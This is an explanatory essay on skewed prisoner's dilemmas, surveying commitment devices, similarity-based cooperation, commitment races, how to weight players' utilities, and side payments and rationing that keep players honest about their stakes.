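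In the paper's main example, each policy cooperates if a certain number is at or below its threshold. That number is the distance between the two policies' thresholds plus an error drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. A player could lower its threshold to defect more often, but this would make the two policies less alike, so the partner would defect more often too.

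The same device works for the yielding rule. Let players always defect with the high stakes, and with the low stakes yield only if the number is at or below their threshold. If both thresholds are 1, each player expects 50. A player who lowers its threshold by a small amount x yields 2x less often, but its partner yields x less often, so its expected payoff becomes

½[20 + 80(1 − x) + 2x] = 50 − 39x.

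Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the high-stakes player's gain from the partner yielding is less than twice the low-stakes player's loss. In the coin-toss example, the gain is 80 times the loss.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also shows that, in certain symmetric games and with a sensible measure of difference, the best equilibrium is unique and treats the players equally. If players choose only how often to yield, the coin-toss game is in this class before the toss, so they would avoid the estate agent's problem. After the toss, the game is no longer symmetric, and it isn't obvious what "similar" should mean.

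Even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, the players may not find it. When the researchers started with two random policies and let each in turn learn the best reply to the other, the policies generally ended up defecting. The policies did find partly cooperative equilibria if the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random policies.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) extends the idea to language models that learn how similar they are to their partners. It defines an equilibrium that depends on a similarity score b. When b = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b = 1, the players are exact copies and must play the best strategy they could share. If b is the chance that a partner would make the same switch, the calculation is the same as for *homo moralis*, and players do best by keeping to the yielding rule when b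 is above 1/80.

### When the players also hide their stakes

The players may know each other's commitments but not each other's circumstances. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) considers players who make conditional commitments after learning their own private information. They can achieve an outcome only if no player would gain by lying about that information and each player, given what they know, expects at least as much as they could secure alone.

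DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, remove the first requirement by letting players prove what they know if the others have made suitable commitments. In their example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point. The country would therefore open its bases only to a rival whose commitment rules out an attack.

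The theorem helps when separate coins decide each player's stakes. A low-stakes player would then accept the yielding rule, but would gain by exaggerating its stakes. If players can prove their stakes, the rule becomes an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't give a reason to yield to a low-stakes player who already knows that the other has the high stakes, because the payoff from yielding, 0, is still less than 1.

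Sharing a program may also reveal secrets that its owner meant to disclose only under certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both players in a sealed environment where they can inspect each other's code and report only what the commitments allow. An inspector must also be sure that the program it examines is the one that will make the decision. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton thought that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough for such arrangements, and warned that players developed independently might not understand each other's commitments.

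The methods ask for quite different kinds of transparency.

| Method | What each player must be able to see |
|---|---|
| Matching programs | The other program's full text, and that this program will really act |
| Simulating programs | A working copy of the other program that can't detect the simulation |
| Commitment devices | Which device the other has chosen, and how it responds to others |
| Similarity | One credible number, possibly with errors |
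| Conditional disclosure | The other's device and, if both commitments allow it, proof of private information |

Two strangers playing a single game may have no way to check each other's commitment, and if so, a causal decision theorist should not commit. Neighbours who meet again can see whether the other yielded last time.

### Racing to commit first

Players who can make visible commitments may use them to get better terms for themselves. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who care only about consequences have a reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully, because agents who learn of a commitment will adapt to it. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both do it at once, they crash. Being first here means choosing before learning about the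 other player's choice, which needn't mean choosing earlier in time.

A skewed prisoner's dilemma is harder to exploit than Chicken, because the low-stakes player does best to defect even against someone who will never yield, whereas a driver in Chicken does best to swerve if the opponent has no steering wheel. Since refusing to yield gains nothing by itself, the players instead race to set the terms of the conditional commitment, which specify how often each side must yield and what else it must do in return.

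In the coin-toss example, player 1 can gain little by committing to a one-sided agreement. Even if the agreement left player 2 with barely more than the 10.5 from mutual defection, player 1 would expect only about 51.8 instead of 50. If player 2 had already committed to refusing such terms, both would defect and get 10.5. Player 1 would have to be about 96% sure of success for the demand to be worth the risk.

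The villages have more to fight over. Both do better than under mutual cooperation if the head village yields in anywhere from 1% to 41% of its low-stakes disputes, but each may rush to commit to the end of that range it prefers. At 1%, the head village expects 5.88 and the tail village 58.6. At 41%, they expect 4.72 and 74.1. If their commitments clash and they always defect, they get 1.57 and 19.4. The tail village does better to demand 41% than to settle for a safe agreement at 20% if it is more than about 85% sure that the head village will accept.

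Agents with good intentions can end up in the same crash. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two artificial agents that each resolve to punish bullies. One defines bullying as asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as asking for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. In the coin-toss example, the two solutions differ only slightly once the roles are known, but two players who each refused to compromise would get 20 and 1.

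Some defenders of updateless choice reply that sensible agents needn't hurry. An updateless agent can wait, think, and then do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. Kokotajlo sees becoming updateless as part of the race, because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. (When he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He was later glad that he couldn't actually bind himself.)

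*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that waiting could prevent foolish commitments, such as one made by an agent that had never heard of a fairer solution. But each of two updateless agents may still refuse to let the other's demand influence its own, because doing so would weaken its position. They are then playing Chicken again, and may start with different beliefs about who will swerve. The essay distinguishes such bargaining problems from collective action problems, in which everyone wants the same result and needs only a way to reach it. The coin-toss example is close to a pure collective action problem. The villages also have a bargaining problem, which better checking wouldn't solve.

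Another common reply is that everyone should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones. The essay objects that this works only if nearly everyone does it and agrees on what is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to handle moderate disagreement about fairness. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair and lists fallbacks that are worse for both sides, and most of all for itself. The two sides meet at a slightly wasteful bargain, and neither gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness.

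However, a player who expects its opponent to back down anyway might refuse to take part. Once the opponent knows there will be no damaging fight, it may ask for more. The opponent could promise not to, but checking that promise means finding out what it would have asked for otherwise. The yielding rule is hard to check for the same reason, since it depends on what the high-stakes player would have done if it had held the low stakes.

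In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed that superintelligent agents could avoid commitment races by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

Work on "safe Pareto improvements" also aims to reduce the damage from clashes. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave both sides at least as well off however the original bargaining would have gone. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda for this work in April 2026. In the coin-toss example, players whose demands clashed could fall back on mutual cooperation, if they could enforce it, and get 31.5 instead of 10.5. But this fallback also makes a greedy demand slightly less risky. The most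 a player could then ask for would be about 51.4, and the player would need to be 93% sure of success instead of 96%.

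## Who counts as disadvantaged, and how the stakes are measured

The 2010 proposal was to submit to a "disadvantaged" player, which could mean one who has more to gain or lose in this game, one who is worse off overall, or one who has the weaker bargaining position. Two players can each verify that the other has promised to yield and still end up fighting, because each thinks the other has less at stake.

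### Three meanings of "disadvantaged"

Suppose Ann and Ben play a prisoner's dilemma for euros and both value each extra euro as much as the last. Ann has €5 million in savings and Ben has €500.

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 21 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Ann has more at stake. If Ben yields, she gets €79 more than she would from mutual cooperation, and he gets €9 less. Ben is worse off overall and has the weaker bargaining position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that a party that stands to gain little from an agreement has a strong bargaining position. If talks about mutual cooperation failed and both defected, Ann would miss out on €1 and Ben on €8.

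With only two players, at least two of the three meanings must apply to the same person. But the poorer player doesn't always have the weaker bargaining position. If Ann and Ben swapped savings, Ann would be poorer, but Ben would still have more to lose if the talks failed.

Now suppose a fair coin decides who gets which row of payoffs, while Ann and Ben keep their own savings. The table shows what each can expect before the toss.

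| Rule | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Both cooperate | 15 | 15 |
| Yield to the player with more at stake | 50 | 50 |
| Yield to the poorer player | 0 | 56 |
| Yield to the weaker bargainer | 6 | 6 |

The ex ante argument therefore supports yielding to the player with more at stake. Ann won't sign a rule that favours the poorer player, because she already knows it will never favour her. Even if a second coin decided who was rich, that rule would give each of them only 28. Yielding to the weaker bargainer is worse for both than no agreement. People may have good moral reasons to give way to the poor, but a self-interested player gets nothing in return for doing so.

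The 2010 comments that mention a "disadvantaged" player don't define the word. Another comment in the same exchange fits this reading, since it proposes that whoever has the most to gain or lose be allowed to defect. Poverty can still matter indirectly. If Ben needs €12 to avoid eviction, he may have more at stake than Ann does with her €100, and the players then need a way to measure stakes other than in euros.

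### What a player can learn from its own payoffs

A commenter on *The true prisoner's dilemma with skewed payoff matrix* argued that the stakes in its scenario can't be measured, because defining the relative value of two things requires more than one possible trade, and each player knows about only one. The author replied that a player only needs to know what sort of utility function the other has.

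The objection is right about a game considered by itself. The paperclip maximizer can lose up to 8 paperclips in the lives game, but we can't tell from that game's payoffs whether that loss would be serious or trivial for it.

But the players can compare stakes without a second game under way. Each only needs to know what else could be at stake for both of them, and roughly how likely that is. A maximizer that might one day play for 400 paperclips can tell that 8 is a small loss. The author's reply needs this addition because a utility function ranks possible outcomes but doesn't show which ones a player is likely to face.

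Greaves and Cotton-Barratt draw the same distinction for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, treating the theories as players in a bargain. Under each theory, a choice can be more or less important than the person's other choices, even though it may make no sense to say that the choice matters more under one theory than under another.

In one example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two theories. A utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one over letting two die, and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. A common-sense theory strongly opposes killing the one, and slightly favours helping the homeless. The table shows how each theory scores her options.

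| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny settles each question with a separate coin toss, her expected score is 0 under both theories. If she instead follows each theory on the question that matters more under that theory, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, and scores 9 under both. This is an improvement on each theory's own scale, so identifying it doesn't require comparing scores between theories.

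Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also found that Nash's bargaining solution selects the coin tosses when applied to Jenny's two questions separately, but the compromise when applied to both together. In practice, nobody can consider every choice they will ever face at once, and there is no privileged way of grouping them. If the questions are independent, a fixed weight gives the same answer either way. Players in skewed dilemmas therefore have a practical reason to agree on a weight, in addition to Armstrong's theorem that a fixed μ is efficient.

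### Why the players still need a weight

Players who compare their own payoffs can see that both can gain, but not which of several beneficial rules to adopt. Suppose a human and a paperclip maximizer are equally likely to face any of three games.

| Game | Human's T, R, P, S (in lives) | Maximizer's T, R, P, S (in paperclips) |
|---|---|---|
| Large for the human | 100, 60, 20, 0 | 4, 3, 1, 0 |
| Medium for both | 40, 30, 10, 0 | 40, 30, 10, 0 |
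| Large for the maximizer | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 100, 60, 20, 0 |

Always cooperating would give the human and the maximizer an average of 31 lives and 31 paperclips. Both do better if each yields in the game that is large for the other. They must still decide what to do in the medium game.

| Medium game | Weight μ, in lives per paperclip | Human expects | Maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer yields | 0.075 to 0.33 | 46.7 lives | 33.3 paperclips |
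| Both cooperate | 0.33 to 3 | 43.3 lives | 43.3 paperclips |
| Human yields | 3 to 13.3 | 33.3 lives | 46.7 paperclips |

All three rules are Pareto-optimal, and both players prefer any of them to always cooperating. The numbers in the middle row match only because the table counts single lives and single paperclips, so the match doesn't make that rule the fair one. If the maximizer counted paperclips in pairs, the same rule would give 43.3 and 21.7.

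Armstrong defined μ so that changes of unit wouldn't affect what the players should do. It is a conversion rate that depends on how each player's utility is scaled. If μ is 2 lives per paperclip and the maximizer starts counting in boxes of 100, its payoffs shrink by a factor of 100 and μ rises to 200 lives per box. If the human starts counting lives in thousands, μ falls by a factor of 1,000. Adding a constant to either player's payoffs changes neither μ nor what the players should do.

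The players can't treat μ as just a number and still be free to rescale their utilities after agreeing on it. If they agreed on μ = 2 and the maximizer then began counting each paperclip as 10 units instead of one, it would have ten times as much influence as before. Perplexed, who had criticized Armstrong's demand for consistency, compared the two utilities to apples and oranges, which can't be added without a rate in apples per orange.

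One reader suggested splitting μ into a factor that converts the units and one for how much each player matters in a particular deal. The conversion factor would stay fixed, while the players could bargain over the second factor each time. Armstrong answered that changing it would lower their utility. The split also assumes that a neutral conversion rate exists, and a human and a paperclip maximizer have no obvious way to find one.

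The human wants a low μ and the maximizer wants a high one. Armstrong conceded that they have to settle this in a single bargain, for which his theorem gives no better method than the existing ones. They could use the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, or value something they both want. Choosing μ by maximizing a weighted sum would require a second weight, and they would argue about that instead.

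The answers to these questions matter less than one might expect. In the three-game example, the players disagree only about the medium game, and either would lose at most an average of 13.3 lives or paperclips by giving in.

### Euros, ranges and variances

A common currency is the simplest way to set the weight. If both players want euros, they can measure their stakes by how much they would pay to get their way. But this counts a euro from Ann as equal to a euro from Ben, even if Ben needs his for rent. It also requires something that both players value. Armstrong suggested dollars, euros or negentropy (roughly, usable energy), and a paperclip maximizer would presumably accept negentropy.

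Another method rescales each player's utility so that that player's worst possible outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. In *Gains from trade* (2013), Armstrong recalled a project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to find a single way of resolving negotiations or merging moral theories. This method had more good properties than the other weightings the project considered, but he called it "very silly".

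One problem is that options nobody would choose can change the weight. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker named Abdullah has four applications and is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient animals do.

| Application | Score if all animals matter | Score if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
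| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiments, each theory's scores have a range of 10, so both theories get the same weight and Abdullah should fund the disease programme. Adding the rat experiments widens the all-animals theory's range to 70, so its weight falls to a seventh of what it was. Abdullah should then fund cash transfers, even though he was never going to fund the rat experiments. Scaling the scores by their standard deviation instead causes the same reversal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among Pareto-optimal options, which would exclude the rat experiments.

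Players in skewed dilemmas would face a similar temptation to misrepresent their stakes. A player who persuades the other that it has no terrible outcomes to fear will seem to have a narrow range of payoffs, which raises its weight in every game. It would also want to exaggerate its stakes in the current game. Considering only Pareto-optimal outcomes removes the influence of irrelevant terrible outcomes, but the players must still agree on which games to include.

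Treutlein shows that scaling utilities to have the same variance can also leave a player worse off than with no agreement. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 to bring player 2 a gain of 3, and player 2 cannot benefit player 1 in return. Player 2 also has an option that would hurt them both. If all four combinations of choices are equally likely, the two players' payoffs have the same variance, so the method weights them equally. It therefore requires player 1 to make the sacrifice, because this raises the total by 2.

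The harmful option affects this result too. Without it, player 2's weight would fall to a third of player 1's, and the sacrifice would be no better or worse than doing nothing. The yielding rule also requires a sacrifice, but before the toss each player can expect a larger gain from the rule, a chance that player 1 in Treutlein's example never had.

### A slug and a galaxy

Armstrong's own proposal in *Gains from trade* takes account of power. He imagines a negotiation between the New Republic, which commands a galaxy, and a slug that may own one leaf. If they scaled each side's utility from its worst outcome to its best and weighted the two equally, a large part of the galaxy's production would go towards satisfying the slug, which the Republic would never accept.

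Armstrong instead measures the stakes by how much each player would gain from controlling the other's decisions. For each player, the outcome without a deal counts as 0, and the outcome if that player also controlled everything the other does counts as 1. The players then maximize the sum of these scaled values. The Republic could gain only a leaf and the slug could gain a galaxy, but both gains are scaled to 1, so nearly all the weight goes to the Republic.

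Armstrong admitted that a player can lose from such a deal. If the deal with the highest total gives one player ½ and the other −¼, the second player would have done better not to take part. He defended accepting such losses with an argument much like the case for yielding. Players who don't know whom they will meet, or who will benefit more, should accept some losing deals because they can expect larger gains from other deals. If each player is equally likely to be on either side of this deal, it is worth an average of ⅛ to each.

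Readers found cases where the method gives strange results. Wei Dai imagined Alice and Carol, who each value every unit of a resource equally. If Alice owns slightly more, Carol has slightly more to gain from controlling Alice than Alice has from controlling Carol, so Carol's utility gets a slightly lower weight and the deal gives Alice everything. If Carol owned slightly more, she would get everything instead. Another reader noticed that Alice might refuse an offer to make them both richer, because Alice would lose everything if Carol overtook her.

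Armstrong replied that when trade-offs are linear, any method that maximizes a sum will usually pick one extreme, and that a player's wins should make up for the losses when averaged over unknown partners. He assumed that players know almost nothing about whom they will meet. But most players have some idea whether they are richer or poorer than their likely partners, and a player who expects to be on the losing side has no reason to commit.

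### Treutlein's way of choosing a compromise

Treutlein rejects the 2013 proposal because he thinks every participant should expect to gain, judged by its own beliefs, and otherwise won't take part. He also points out that maximizing a sum isn't special, since every Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes some weighted sum. He would first choose the outcome with a bargaining solution, then derive the weight from it.

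In his example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. They live in separate places and can spend their resources on either person's goals. Each unit spent on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns in each place, so the first units Alice spends on them do more for Bob than the last units he spends himself. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2.

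Under the Nash solution, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. At that point, spending a little more on Bob's goals raises his utility by about half as much as it lowers Alice's, so one unit of his utility counts for about 1.9 units of hers. They must both use this rate, because if their rates differed, they could change their spending in opposite directions and both do better.

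Treutlein then extends the model to cooperation across a large universe. Each player has a type, which covers its values and circumstances and affects its beliefs about how common the other types are. A compromise benefits a type only if the help it expects from other types outweighs what it loses when its own members compromise. Both amounts depend on how common it thinks each type is.

The gains can shrink quickly when a player doubts that potential partners exist. In one version with two types and square-root returns, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability each type assigns to meeting the other, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly.

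Players who can't communicate must also guess which compromise others will choose. Treutlein prefers the Nash solution partly because similar reasoners elsewhere are likely to find it. As tentative evidence, he says his Google Scholar searches consistently found more than ten times as many papers about it as about the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. This is a modest argument for choosing one weight over another, and he admits that Nash's fame and the age of his solution may explain some of the difference.

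Treutlein and Armstrong disagree less about yielding than this suggests. Treutlein accepts that players can apply the Nash solution to their expected payoffs over many possible games, even if they may then lose in some of them. The yielding rule is an agreement of this kind. He rules out deals that a player should expect, at the start, to lose from.

### Why players exaggerate

Even an agreed weight helps little if the players can lie about their payoffs. Suppose each player independently has a 10% chance of high stakes, and only that player knows the result. High stakes bring payoffs of 100, 60, 20 and 0, and low stakes bring 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player announces its stakes, and a court enforces the yielding rule as written. Players who claim low stakes must cooperate, and those who claim high stakes defect.

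If both always told the truth, each would expect

0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 11.63,

compared with 8.7 if they always cooperated. But a player with low stakes does better by lying, whatever the other says.

| A player with low stakes | Other claims high stakes | Other claims low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0 | 3 |
| Claims high stakes | 1 | 4 |

These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, because a player who claims high stakes is allowed to defect. A player whose stakes really are high also does best by claiming so. Both players therefore always claim high stakes and defect, for an expected payoff of 2.9 each. In 81% of cases, neither player's stakes are high, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3.

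The court could order players who both claim high stakes to cooperate. If everyone lied, each would then expect 8.7, but lying would become even more tempting, because two false claims would no longer lead to mutual defection.

### Paying to be believed

Side payments can discourage exaggeration. Suppose the payoffs are in money and a player who claims high stakes must pay 2 to a partner who claims low stakes and yields. A player with low stakes then gets 2 by telling the truth and 1 by lying if the other player claims high stakes, and 3 by telling the truth and 2 by lying if the other player claims low stakes. A player with high stakes will still claim them, since paying 2 to get 100 is better than getting 60. With any payment between 1 and 20, each player does best by telling the truth, whatever the other player claims.

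Each player is equally likely to pay or receive, so the payments cancel out on average and each expects the full 11.63. The payment also removes the yielding player's reason to complain, since that player now gets 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues that payments can reveal how much people value things. Alice and Bob are dividing 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Without payments, the usual bargaining solutions give each of them 50 tokens, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. Both would be better off if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice some of the money. When he offers to buy a token and she accepts, they learn who values it more without observing each other's preferences directly.

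There is no agreed way for Alice and Bob to divide the money. The essay argues that Alice should get $500 million, because Bob can't make his billion without her agreement. One reader replied that this gives no value to Bob's ability to get a better exchange rate. Another thought a purely rational Alice shouldn't expect more than $1, the most she could earn from the tokens herself. Players in a symmetric skewed dilemma avoid this dispute if they fix the payment before they learn their stakes, since neither knows yet who will pay.

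The author also mentions the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding dishonestly. This works when the money goes to a separate seller. If the loser received it, the loser would want to bid higher to drive up the price. A payment fixed in advance doesn't have this flaw.

Payments also require players to have money. A person with a life at stake may be unable to outbid a rich person with a trivial interest, and the essay acknowledges that its argument assumes everyone can afford to bid what a thing is worth to them. The player allowed to defect must also keep its promise to pay. If a court can enforce that promise, it may also be able to enforce a contract to yield, though it still needs the payments to learn who should yield.

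Instead of paying money, agents could transfer some of their weight in later joint decisions, as *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests. An agent whose partner yielded would then have less weight in those decisions. This would discourage false claims, but each change in the weight sacrifices some of the gains from keeping μ fixed.

### Rationing claims of high stakes

Players who expect many similar games can manage without payments by limiting how often each may claim high stakes. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed grouping many independent decisions and requiring each person's reports across the group to match the frequencies that everyone expects. In the example above, players facing 100 games would each have to claim high stakes exactly ten times.

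A false claim now uses up one that the player may need in another game. If the other player is honest, claiming high stakes gains the player an extra 38 on average in a high-stakes game and an extra 1 in a low-stakes one. Using a claim in a low-stakes game instead of a high-stakes one therefore loses the player a net 37. The player can work this out without comparing its payoffs with anyone else's.

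The ration still forces players to misreport some games. A player with thirteen high-stakes games must describe three of them as low, and one with seven must describe three low-stakes games as high. On average, a player must misreport about 2.4 games out of 100, but only about 24 out of 10,000, or 0.24%. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, in every equilibrium of their method, the losses caused by private information become negligible as the number of decisions grows.

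Players can still argue about how large each ration should be. If one player may claim high stakes twenty times and the other only ten, the first will get its way more often, just as it would with a larger weight. Before the games begin, each player therefore has a reason to exaggerate how often its stakes will be high. A village that really has more to lose in 97% of disputes would need a large ration, but its neighbour might not believe the claim.

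The method also depends on the games being independent and on players being able to plan across them. A farmer who has used all ten claims before a drought has none left when the harvest is at risk. If the games arrive one at a time, a player who reaches the last few with more claims than they need loses nothing by using the extra ones dishonestly.

Rationing makes claims more honest, but a player who truthfully reports low stakes can still defect when the game is played. To prevent that, the players also need a court, a binding program or a relationship they don't want to lose. Rationing can't help two strangers who will play only once, because it works by limiting how often each player can claim high stakes over several games.
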